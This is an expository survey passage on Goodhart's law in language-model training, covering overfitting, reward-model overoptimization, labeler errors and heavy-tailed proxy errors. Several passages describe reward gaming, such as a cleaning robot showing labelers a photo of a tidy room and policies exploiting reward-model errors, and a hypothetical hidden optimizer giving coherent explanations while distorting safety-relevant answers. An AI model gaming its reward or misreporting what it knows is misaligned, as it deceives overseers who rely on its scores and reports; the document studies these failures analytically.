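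Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in pretraining. They fine-tuned each copy on the same data, using the best learning rate for each. Before fine-tuning, the copies with more pretraining did better on every benchmark tested. After fine-tuning on a dataset of human preferences about assistant responses, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 percent lower than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2 percent lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of a copy pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

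These copies came from a single training run in which the learning rate changed over time, so they differed in more than the amount of pretraining. Springer and colleagues therefore trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero at the end of each run. They then added random noise to the parameters. Noise of a given size did more damage to models that had trained on more tokens. As pretraining increased, the noisy models' perplexity (the exponential of the average log-loss per token) first fell and then rose, while the models without noise kept improving. Fine-tuning with a large enough learning rate gave the same pattern.

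This looks like a Goodhart effect if the goal is a model that fine-tunes well, because optimizing the loss further helps at first but hurts after a certain point. The effect doesn't contradict strict propriety, because log-loss depends only on the probabilities a network produces. Two networks with identical probabilities can differ in how easily parameter changes damage them, and the loss doesn't measure that difference.

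The effect may not matter much for larger models. It didn't appear in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, and the affected 1-billion-parameter model had trained on more than a hundred times the usual compute-optimal amount of data. Smaller fine-tuning steps reduce the damage, though they limit how much the model can learn.

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how well the loss predicts success when a model gets several attempts at a problem. They trained transformers to find paths through graphs and tested checkpoints from different points in training. They measured success by Pass@N, the chance that at least one of N attempts is correct. The KL divergence from the data distribution, which differs from expected log-loss only by a constant, fell throughout training. It predicted Pass@N reasonably well for small N, but for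 large N it was a worse predictor than a measure called the coverage profile, and checkpoints with lower divergence sometimes had lower Pass@N.

The coverage profile is the probability that a response drawn from the data is one that the model underrates by a factor of at least N:

Cov_N = P[p(y|x) / q(y|x) ≥ N]

where p is the data distribution and q is the model. Despite the name, a lower value is better. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio, so a model can have a good average while badly underrating a few responses.

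Suppose the correct solution to a problem makes up 10 percent of the responses in the data. Model A gives it a probability of 0.1 percent and divides the rest among the other responses in proportion to their frequency in the data. Model B gives every response in the data half of its true probability and puts the other half on nonsense.

| | KL divergence | Chance of the correct solution in one attempt | In 50 attempts |
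|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.37 | 0.1% | 5% |
| Model B | 0.69 | 5% | 92% |

Model A has the lower loss, but if a program can check the attempts, Model B is far more useful.

There is a limit to how far the two measures can come apart. Chen and colleagues show that

Cov_N ≤ KL / (log N − 1)

for N of at least e. With N at 100, the bound for Model A is 0.102 and the actual value is 0.1, so the example is close to the worst case. As the divergence approaches zero, the coverage problem disappears.

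The loss can also be much worse than the coverage. An event with probability 1 in 1,000 is missing from a sample of 1,000 cases about 37 percent of the time. Maximum likelihood then gives the event zero probability and has an infinite expected loss, although the only event it badly underrates occurs once in a thousand cases. Chen and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood tends to produce good coverage even when the divergence over a long text is large, if some setting of the parameters reproduces the data distribution.

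Most of this is a weak correlation rather than a Goodhart effect, because the loss and the coverage profile reach their best values at the same point. For part of the training run, though, the loss improved while coverage got worse. Developers who chose the checkpoint with the lowest loss would then have chosen one that was worse for repeated attempts. Chen and colleagues designed a selection method around coverage, and it found better checkpoints.

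### Recording who said what

Changing what the model predicts might address false statements in the data, which more training doesn't fix. Bengio and colleagues (2026) propose rewriting the dataset before training so that a sentence asserting X becomes a record that a particular source asserted X, along with details such as the date. This record is true even if X is false. The system writes a statement as a plain fact only if it is a direct measurement, the result of a computation, a proof, or a hypothesis whose truth the model has to estimate. In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) give the example of a company that says its product is safe. The dataset records that the company said so on a certain date, and whether the product is safe remains an open question.

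X then becomes a latent variable, which is something the data don't show directly but that helps to explain them. Suppose 60 percent of similar products are safe, companies with safe products say so 95 percent of the time, and companies with unsafe ones say so 80 percent of the time. The probability that a company calls its product safe is

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.89

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the product is safe, given that the company said so, is 0.57/0.89, or 0.64. A predictor of company statements should output 0.89, the probability that the company says the product is safe, while a predictor of safety should output 0.64. If the product also passes an independent test that 95 percent of safe products and 10 percent of unsafe ones pass, the probability that it is safe rises to 0.94.

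During training, a component called the Explainer suggests latent statements that could account for each record. If the record is that someone asserted X, the suggestions must include "X is true". The predictor assigns probabilities to these statements, and training adjusts the probabilities according to how well the statements explain the data. One fact can explain what many sources say, so Bengio and colleagues expect training to favor learning about the world over imitating each source.

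The method would also help with the birthday problem. Someone could ask for the probability that a person was born on March 7 and get 1/365, instead of a date the model drew at random.

Bengio and colleagues discuss the objection that the scheme seems to require a position on whether moral and other contested claims can be true. They reply that "A said that torture is wrong" is true or false on any view of ethics. Their case for accuracy covers only claims that have a definite truth value, and they don't promise that the system would find moral truth. This answers the objection, but the method may therefore not help with some of the questions people care about most.

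A more serious objection is that outside mathematics and science, nearly all the data would be records of what people said. A model might rarely see plain factual statements about history or politics, and might not learn what it means for such a statement to be true. Bengio and colleagues reply that the required latent statements give the model practice in every domain, and that in some domains measurements and proofs connect factual statements to reality. They also assume that true facts usually give the shortest explanation of what many people say, and that the distinction between assertion and fact carries over to new subjects because language builds new sentences from familiar parts. They say these assumptions still need empirical testing.

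I think the proposal depends heavily on these assumptions. Where most people are right, "X is true" and "people like this believe X" explain the same records about equally well. They differ when people share a misconception, and a model that had learned the second meaning would then confidently repeat the error. Measurements can distinguish the two meanings, but they are scarce in the domains where the objection applies.

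Another objection is that a model's answers may not reflect what it has internally represented as true. Making them do so is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. For example, a model might represent that a product is dangerous and still answer that it is safe. Bengio and colleagues reply that their system has to express its reasoning as explicit statements, whose probabilities feed into the final answer. A plausible explanation that doesn't support its conclusion would make these probabilities inconsistent, and the training objective penalizes inconsistency.

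They concede that this solves only part of the problem. A network may represent things it can't express in words, and its parameters could in principle contain a hidden optimizer that gives coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. They argue that such an optimizer would have to either reveal itself in its explanations or keep up a coordinated pattern of errors. Their bound on dangerous predictors is meant to make such a pattern unlikely, so this part of the reply depends on the bound holding.

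The proposal is also incomplete, because the 2026 paper states what the rewriting step should achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. If the step misclassifies a claim as a direct observation, the model will treat the claim as a fact.

### Reward models and approval

Reward models have a similar problem. A comparison records that a labeler preferred one response to another, while the developers want to know which response is better. With enough data, a reward model could predict the labelers' choices perfectly and still give high scores to bad responses that they approve of.

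Suppose labelers judge a cleaning robot through a camera, and the robot holds a photograph of a tidy room in front of the lens. The labelers approve, and a reward model that predicts their approval has made no error. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't lower the model's score for this behavior, whereas more labels can correct a model that overrates an output labelers would reject.

Using a text predictor as the judge doesn't avoid the problem. If developers ask it how people would react to a plan, it predicts how much they would approve, so a search for the plan with the best predicted reaction could also find the photograph. Without such a search, the predictor may give sensible, humanlike judgments, but they will include human biases and habits.

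One possible fix is to treat approval as evidence about what people want, just as the rewritten dataset treats an assertion as evidence about X. Approval based on a false belief would then be weak evidence, but this approach requires a model of how people make mistakes. The Bradley–Terry model allows only for random variation in labelers' choices, so an error that most labelers share looks like a real difference in quality. More complex methods of inferring people's goals from their behavior often assume random mistakes too, and there is no agreed alternative model of human error.

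Shared errors affect both kinds of training, but optimizing a reward can make them much worse. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, and 70 percent of the answers in the training text are that wrong answer. A model that predicts the text perfectly gives the wrong answer 70 percent of the time. A policy optimized against a perfect reward model with a weak penalty gives the wrong answer almost every time, just as the policy in the earlier example almost always chose "rain".

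## Regressional Goodhart: selecting for noise along with quality

The policy in the last example gave a wrong answer because most labelers shared a misconception. Random errors, which favor no particular answer, cause a milder problem whenever someone picks the highest-scoring candidate.

### Picking the best of 1,000

Suppose a developer scores 1,000 responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score M is the response's true quality G plus an error. Across responses, G and the error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), so the scores have a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the winning score averages √2 × 3.24, or 4.58.

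Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average each makes up half of the winning score. The winner's expected quality is therefore 2.29, which is much better than the average response's quality of 0 but only half of the winner's expected score. If a developer could select on quality directly, the winner's expected quality would be 3.24.

| Candidates | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality |
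|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 |

More generally, if quality has variance s², the error has variance σ², and both average zero, then

E[G | M] = M × s² / (s² + σ²)

If the error's standard deviation is 3 instead of 1, the fraction falls to one tenth. The best of 1,000 then has an average score of 10.3 and an average quality of 1.03. Selecting on a noisier score improves quality less. As long as the errors are normal, harder selection never lowers the expected quality, but errors with heavier tails can cancel the gain.

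### The optimizer's curse and the Bayesian correction

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option is worth less, on average, than its estimate. With three equally good options and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the average shortfall is 0.85.

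The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, but it shrinks more slowly than the original paper reported. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54. In that case, the analyst picks the best option 73 percent of the time but still overestimates the chosen option's value on average.

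An estimate is unbiased if its errors average to zero for options of any given true value. Someone who chooses by the estimates needs a different property, that the true values of all options with a given estimate average to that estimate. In the example with 1,000 responses, M has the first property and M/2 has the second.

Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayes' rule. The analyst chooses a prior for the true values and a model of the errors' size, then ranks the options by their expected value given the estimates. With normal distributions, this means multiplying each score by s²/(s² + σ²), which pulls it toward the average. The winner's score falls from 4.58 to 2.29, and on average its true value matches the adjusted score.

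If the errors are all the same size, the correction makes the analyst's expectations more accurate but leaves the ranking, and so the choice, unchanged. It can change the choice when some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose the true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An estimate of 3 with an error of standard deviation 2 shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of 2 with an error of standard deviation 0.5 shrinks only to 1.6.

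*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post about the paper, presents this correction as a fairly simple solution. Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, withdrew a similar claim because the correction assumes that the prior is right. Suppose the analyst believes that quality and error each have a variance of 1, but the true variances are 0.5 for quality and 1.5 for error. The winner's score still averages 4.58 and the analyst expects a quality of 2.29, but the winner's quality actually averages 1.15. The analyst can't detect the mistake from the scores, because their variance is 2 either way.

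Demski thinks that calibration deals with regressional Goodhart better than a Bayesian prior does. Someone who has often seen estimates of 4.58 turn out to be worth 1.15 can correct the next one without knowing why they were too high. But this requires many past cases with similar estimates, and a strong optimizer picks candidates with unusually high estimates. *AISC team report* (2023), by a group at the research program AI Safety Camp, similarly argues that optimization usually leads away from the cases where designers have plenty of data about true value, so the correction depends heavily on a prior that is hard to specify. The exact calculation may also require too much computation.

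### Random outcomes and lucky samples

Log-loss training involves two kinds of noise, and only one of them leads to regressional Goodhart.

Randomness in the outcomes is the harmless kind of noise under log loss. An accurate forecast's probabilities reflect it, and it adds the same entropy to every forecast's expected loss, so it can't give a worse forecast a lower expected loss.

Formulas for how a language model's loss falls with scale include a floor to account for this entropy. A common one, the Chinchilla law, is

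loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are fitted constants. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, interpret E as the unpredictability of language itself. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, fitted curves to the losses of several training methods and got floors between 1.89 and 1.96 nats per token. If those methods would reach the best possible predictor with unlimited data and compute, the floor is the entropy of the text. The estimate is rough, since it extrapolates from datasets of at most 1.6 billion tokens.

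The harmful kind of noise is sampling error, which leads to overfitting. This error differs between models, so choosing the model with the lowest sample loss selects partly for luck, just as choosing the highest score did.

Suppose a city has ten years of weather records, and the chance of rain is 0.7 every day, independently of other days. A model with a single probability for all days learns a value very close to 0.7. Its loss is about 0.611 on both the records and future days. Another model has a separate probability for each of the 365 calendar dates, fitted to ten days each. Its average loss on the records is about 0.556, which is lower than the loss from predicting the true probability. Its expected loss on future days is infinite, because about ten of the dates will have had rain in all ten years, and the model gives dry weather on those dates a probability of zero.

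Shrinkage helps here too. If the model starts from a uniform prior, which amounts to adding one rainy and one dry day to each date's count, its expected loss on future days falls to 0.649, still worse than 0.611. The prior doesn't shrink the estimates enough because it treats the dates as unrelated, when they all have the same chance of rain.

In the example with 1,000 responses, harder selection always raised the expected quality because the candidates varied as much in quality as in error. The separate dates differ only by luck. Something similar probably happens late in training a network. Early on, the network mostly learns patterns that also hold in new text. Once it has learned most of those, further steps increasingly fit accidents of the sample, and the expected loss can rise while the training loss continues to fall.

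### Choosing among a fixed set of models

Developers detect overfitting with a validation set, data kept out of training. They often then choose the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which selects for luck as well as quality. Rewarding a policy for measured reductions in loss would do the same. A standard bound limits how much luck can matter.

1. Take one model, fixed before anyone looks at the validation data. Let R be the range of possible losses. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the model's average loss on n independent examples differs from its expected loss by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−2nε²/R²).
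2. With N models, the probability that at least one of them is off by that much is at most N times as large.
3. Set this probability equal to a small number δ and solve for ε:

ε = R × √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

Suppose no model gives the actual outcome a probability below 1 percent, so that losses lie between 0 and 4.6 nats. With 1,000 models, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 4.6 × √(10.6/20,000), or about 0.11 nats. The probability is then at least 95 percent that all 1,000 measured losses are within 0.11 nats of the true losses, in which case the model with the lowest measured loss is at most 0.21 nats worse than the best of the 1,000.

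The bound grows slowly with the number of models, from 0.06 nats for one model to 0.14 for a million. Reducing it from 0.11 to 0.01 takes about 1.1 million examples. The bound is often higher than necessary for checkpoints from one training run, because a validation set that happens to be easy lowers all of their losses together.

The bound is of little use for training itself, where the candidates are all possible settings of the parameters. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 16 billion settings, and with a billion examples the bound is about 10.8 nats, more than the full range of losses. Tokens in the same document also aren't independent, so n is smaller than the number of tokens. Experiments are a better guide to how much networks overfit.

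Researchers can also limit selection for luck by keeping some measurements out of the selection process. Kim and colleagues chose their training methods by validation loss and ran no benchmarks until they had finished. The methods with lower validation loss also did better on the benchmarks, so the improvements were probably real.

### Repeated passes over limited text

Developers have usually pretrained language models with a single pass over a very large dataset, which allows little overfitting. This may change. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold each year while the supply of web text grows by 3 percent.

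Researchers trained models on only 200 million tokens to see what happens when text runs out. For a model with 300 million parameters, additional passes over the tokens first lowered the loss on held-out text and then raised it. Even after the researchers tuned the number of passes for each model size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best held-out loss with standard settings was 3.75.

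Stronger weight decay, which pulls a network's parameters toward zero during training, helped a great deal. It resembles shrinkage under a prior that favors small parameters. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one, and with tuned weight decay the held-out loss kept falling as the models grew. Kim and colleagues estimate that the loss would level off at 3.43 for a single model of unlimited size and at 3.17 for an unlimited ensemble, which averages the predictions of separately trained models. The models in the best large ensembles were individually more overfitted than the best single model, perhaps because each had learned different features of the data.

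Lovelace and colleagues measured the cost of repetition more directly. They trained hundreds of models for up to 16 passes and compared each one's held-out loss with what the Chinchilla law would predict if the repeated tokens were new. The excess loss grew faster than in proportion to the number of repetitions, and it was greater for larger models and smaller datasets. In its simplest form, their formula adds a penalty to the Chinchilla law:

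penalty = P × (passes after the first) × (parameters / unique tokens)

Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70 percent. A repeated token still has some value in this formula because it also counts toward D in the Chinchilla law, but eventually the penalty outweighs the benefit.

They also tested a more detailed version of the formula by training the models it predicted would be best. For 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of compute, the model chosen with the Chinchilla law had 700 million parameters and was trained for ten passes over the data, reaching a perplexity of 20.4. The model chosen with the new formula had 2.2 billion parameters and reached 17.7 after three passes.

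*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) compared training loss with held-out loss for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on a dataset of one billion tokens. Late in training, runs with 512 sequences per step had a lower training loss than runs with 64, but their held-out loss was higher and eventually began to rise. Runs with 16 sequences per step also ended with a lower training loss and a higher held-out loss than runs with 64. Choosing the batch size by training loss would therefore have selected a worse predictor.

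| Training setup | Best number of passes | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| 512 sequences per step | 8 | 3.124 |
| 64 sequences per step | 20 | 2.977 |
| 64 sequences per step, with changes for repeated data | 32 | 2.946 |

The changes in the last row included regrouping the documents into new sequences on every pass and applying weight decay to the token embeddings. Min suggests that smaller batches help because noisier updates make it harder for the network to fit chance patterns in its sample. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, instead lowered the held-out loss by adding a training task that hides random parts of the input.

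None of these methods makes repetition harmless. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that held-out loss rises after enough passes for every model size and amount of data, although more unique data delays the rise. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) likewise found that more unique text allows more useful passes in a 300-million-parameter model.

Repetition may be less of a problem when the goal isn't to predict new text. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning for more passes over fewer long reasoning examples can work better than using the same compute on more examples. This is consistent with OpenAI's decision to keep fine-tuning InstructGPT after it started to overfit.

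### Errors in human comparisons

A reward model can also overfit its finite sample of comparisons. More comparisons reduce this sampling error but leave any mistakes that labelers share.

Suppose 70 percent of all possible labelers prefer one response to another, so the true difference in Bradley–Terry scores is 0.85. An estimate from 100 labelers has a standard error of about 0.22, compared with about 0.02 for an estimate from 10,000. If the 70 percent are mistaken, the larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of how strongly people prefer the worse response.

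The rate at which labelers agree doesn't show how much of either error is present. InstructGPT's labelers agreed on about 73 percent of comparisons. If labelers are interchangeable and judge independently, and a share p of them prefer one response, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If every comparison were equally difficult, 73 percent agreement would mean that 84 percent of labelers side with the majority, and a perfect reward model could predict an individual's choice 84 percent of the time. But labelers would also agree 73 percent of the time if they were unanimous on 46 percent of the comparisons and evenly split on the rest, and then no model could predict their choices more than 73 percent of the time. The 72.4 percent accuracy of InstructGPT's reward models might therefore be close to the maximum possible or well below it.

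High agreement isn't evidence of good judgment either. Labelers who all make the same mistake agree perfectly.

In the example with 1,000 responses, quality again has a variance of 1, but the error now has two independent parts, each with a variance of 0.5. One part is a mistake that labelers share, and the other is the reward model's sampling error. Unlimited comparisons would eliminate the sampling error.

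| Comparisons used to fit the reward model | Winner's score from the reward model | Score based on many new labelers | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 4.58 | 3.44 | 2.29 |
| Unlimited | 3.97 | 3.97 | 2.65 |

More comparisons make the chosen response better, but they can't raise its expected quality above 2.65. They also increase the labelers' shared error on the chosen response from 1.15 to 1.32, because a high score now requires either real quality or shared error.

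### What fresh data can reveal

In the table's first row, the developers can discover part of the error by asking new labelers about the winning response, since their judgments imply a score of 3.44 instead of 4.58. In the second row, the new labelers' judgments match the reward model's score exactly, so asking more labelers would not reveal that the score is 1.32 too high.

A text predictor doesn't have this problem if the goal is to predict text. New text from the same source gives an unbiased estimate of its expected loss, provided that the developers haven't used that text for training or selection. The difference between this estimate and the training loss shows how much the training loss understates the expected loss. Manheim and Garrabrant consider regressional Goodhart unavoidable for any inexact metric, but for a predictor the metric becomes more exact as the sample grows. With enough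 data, the gap between training loss and expected loss can become as small as the developers like.

No comparable source of fresh data shows whether human judgments match what people really value. Developers can make partial checks, such as running a program to see whether it works, giving experts more time, or inspecting the room that the cleaning robot was supposed to tidy. Each check can expose some shared mistakes, but it covers only certain tasks or relies on further human judgment. Testing a reward model on a different group of labelers, as OpenAI did, can expose the biases of one group but not those that people generally share. Gao, Schulman and Hilton could measure the whole gap in their experiments only because a large model's score defined what counted as good.

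The predictor loses this advantage if developers want true statements, because new text from the same source contains the same misconceptions as the training text.

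## Extremal Goodhart: leaving the region where the proxy was accurate

Harder selection never does harm when the noise is normal and independent of quality. But when a policy is optimized against a reward model, quality often rises for a while and then falls as optimization continues. The usual explanation is that the optimizer has reached responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, and high scores on these responses no longer indicate high quality.

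### The gold-reward experiments

Human judgments at every stage of optimization would cost too much, which is why Gao and colleagues used a stand-in for human raters. It was a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project, which they called the gold model. The experiment had three steps:

1. A policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model always marked the one it scored higher as better. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers kept 10,000 for validation.
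2. They fitted proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters to the other comparisons.
3. They optimized responses against each proxy, with either best-of-n or PPO, and recorded the gold score as optimization went on.

They measured optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's gold score to zero. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

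best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then had some success predicting results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

The peak of each curve is where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and the gold score there is α²/(4β). The entire gain is gone at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d. The peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gold score of β times that distance, and the gain is gone at e times the distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. The constants in this table are only illustrative:

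| | Best-of-n (α = 1, β = 0.2) | Reinforcement learning (α = 1, β = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.25 (n of about 1,400) | 20 |
| Gold score at the peak | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| KL divergence where the gain is gone | 25 (n of about 200 billion) | 148 |

Larger proxies had a smaller β. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the proxy's size, so β determined the peak's location. Lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 in the example moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 106. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. There was weak evidence that proxies with the same log-loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and amount of data.

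Two other results were less expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about as large. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning didn't improve the gold score a policy achieved at a given KL divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty result may depend on their training settings.

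### Which form of Goodhart's law bends the curve

The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d. Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between that slope and α as regressional Goodhart, because noise in the proxy makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, because the gold score fell, whereas with only independent normal noise it would have kept rising with the proxy score.

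This is a plausible reading of the curves, but the curves are not a direct test of it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that noise with a different distribution could also make the gold score fall.

Their formula does suggest one way to tell the two forms apart. Suppose developers collect new comparisons and fit a new reward model k times during training, so that the policy moves a distance of d/k against each one. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

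k × (d/k) × [α − β log(d/k)] = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

The additional gain depends on β, not α. Fresh comparisons reduce the extremal problem because each new reward model is trained on the current policy's responses, but they don't change the regressional part. With the constants in the table, refitting once halfway to the peak would raise the final gold score from 1.79 to 3.03. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down for large k.

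### What later experiments found

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reproduced the rise and fall using open models from the Pythia family and a different gold model. For best-of-n, the fall was hard to see at the values of n that the researchers had the compute to test, so they added random errors to 25 percent of the labels to make it clearer. Best-of-n with a fairly accurate reward model may therefore be safe at the values of n that developers normally use.

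Aouad and colleagues supplied a formula for the amount of data, which the original experiments had not found. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons to train proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The gain in gold score was roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence. If the data are what holds the policy back, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by only about 25 percent. The formula levels off instead of falling because the best policy within a generous limit doesn't have to use all of it. A policy that does use all of it may still lose quality.

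The true reward can fall even when the proxy isn't a learned reward model. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained agents in small artificial environments such as grids and trees. Each proxy reward mixed the true reward with an unrelated random one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments.

They explain this geometrically. Both rewards increase until the agent reaches the boundary of what is possible. It can then raise the proxy further only by moving along the boundary. Suppose a robot has three hours, a room takes an hour to clean and a window takes half an hour. The owner cares only about rooms, but the proxy counts rooms and windows equally. While the robot has time to spare, it can clean more of both, and it might fill the three hours with two rooms and two windows. After that, replacing a room with two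 windows raises the proxy by one, so the robot ends with six windows and no rooms. The proxy gave windows too much weight from the beginning, but this did no harm while the robot had time to spare.

In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), the fall depends on which kind of answer has the more variable scores. Suppose a reward model's scores for correct answers have a mean of μ_c and a standard deviation of σ_c, the scores for wrong answers have a mean of μ_w and a standard deviation of σ_w, and both are normal. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-n first improves accuracy and then reduces it. The best wrong score catches up with the best correct one at roughly

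n = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²]

If the means differ by 1, with σ_c = 1 and σ_w = 1.25, this happens at about 3,000 samples. If σ_w is 1.5 instead, it happens at about 7 samples. Normally distributed errors can therefore cause a fall if their spread depends on quality.

### Why the tail of the error matters

Even errors that are independent of quality can cancel the benefit of selection if very large ones are common enough. Suppose half of all responses are good (G = 1), half are bad (G = 0), and the score M is G plus an independent error. A good response with a score of m has an error of m − 1, and a bad one has an error of m. The odds that a response with this score is good are therefore

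p(m − 1) / p(m)

where p is the density of the error. The table gives the resulting probability for a normal error with a standard deviation of 1, an exponential error with density proportional to exp(−|x|), and a power-law error with density proportional to 1/(1 + |x|)⁴.

| Score | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 94% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 76% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 59% |
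| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

With normally distributed errors, an error of 10 is so much rarer than an error of 9 that a response scoring 10 is almost certainly good. With power-law errors, an error of 100 is nearly as likely as an error of 99, so a score of 100 contains almost no information about quality. A developer who accepts only responses scoring about 100 does barely better than one who picks at random, and much worse than one who accepts responses scoring about 1.

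In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove similar results for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, the expected goal plateaus, which they call a weak Goodhart's law. With power-law errors, it rises, then falls back to the average for unselected candidates. Among the top candidates, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated, which they call a strong Goodhart's law.

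A high overall correlation between the measure and the goal gives little protection. When the error is thick-tailed and the goal is bounded, one suggested rule is to select at least a fraction of about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is that correlation. With a correlation of 0.99, this means keeping at least the top 14 percent. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. If the goal also follows a power law, the outcome depends on whether the goal or the error has the thicker tail. When the goal does, extreme scores mostly come from extreme quality, and the measure works well even at the top.

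These results make regressional and extremal Goodhart harder to distinguish. The error is still independent noise, but its effect depends on how strong the selection is.

### Errors that depend on quality

With independent errors, the worst outcome in these models is that selection achieves nothing, but if errors depend on the goal, selection can do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, so checking those two statistics would not reveal a problem. However, the error's tail is thicker for worse outcomes, and the expected goal falls without limit as selection on the measure gets stricter.

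In Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dependence is harmless when the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error. If a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, selecting candidates with a measure above a high threshold m gives an expected goal of about

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

This keeps rising with m because jointly normal variables are related linearly, so a measure that helps at first keeps helping however large m gets.

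In their other case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the goal is small. Selection then drives the goal to its minimum. In this model, a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, because any very large error then comes with an even smaller goal. The thickness of the tail alone therefore doesn't determine how bad the outcome is.

### What a KL penalty can prevent

Developers use a KL penalty to keep a policy close to responses for which the reward model is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail completely when the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

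Suppose the reward model's error on a response from the starting policy exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses and average 1,500. If a new policy produces such errors 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaves as before, the average score rises by about 15. The KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.15, because the change affects few responses. If the new policy instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 responses, the average score again rises by about 15, but the KL divergence is 0.0003. In both cases, the quality of nearly all responses is unchanged.

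For a normally distributed score, the average can rise by at most √(2 × KL) standard deviations, so a KL divergence of 0.0003 allows a rise of only about 0.02 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues prove that with independent, light-tailed errors and no upper limit on quality, weakening the penalty enough can raise the optimal policy's expected quality to any level. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies have an arbitrarily high score and a KL divergence near zero, but are no better in quality than the starting policy. Training wouldn't necessarily find one of these policies, and limiting the range of the reward would rule them out.

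They then checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses from a chat model. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for high-scoring strings, but a policy that used the best one in 1 percent of its responses would gain only about 0.02 in average score, with a KL divergence of about 13. These tests suggest light tails, but they covered very few of the possible strings.

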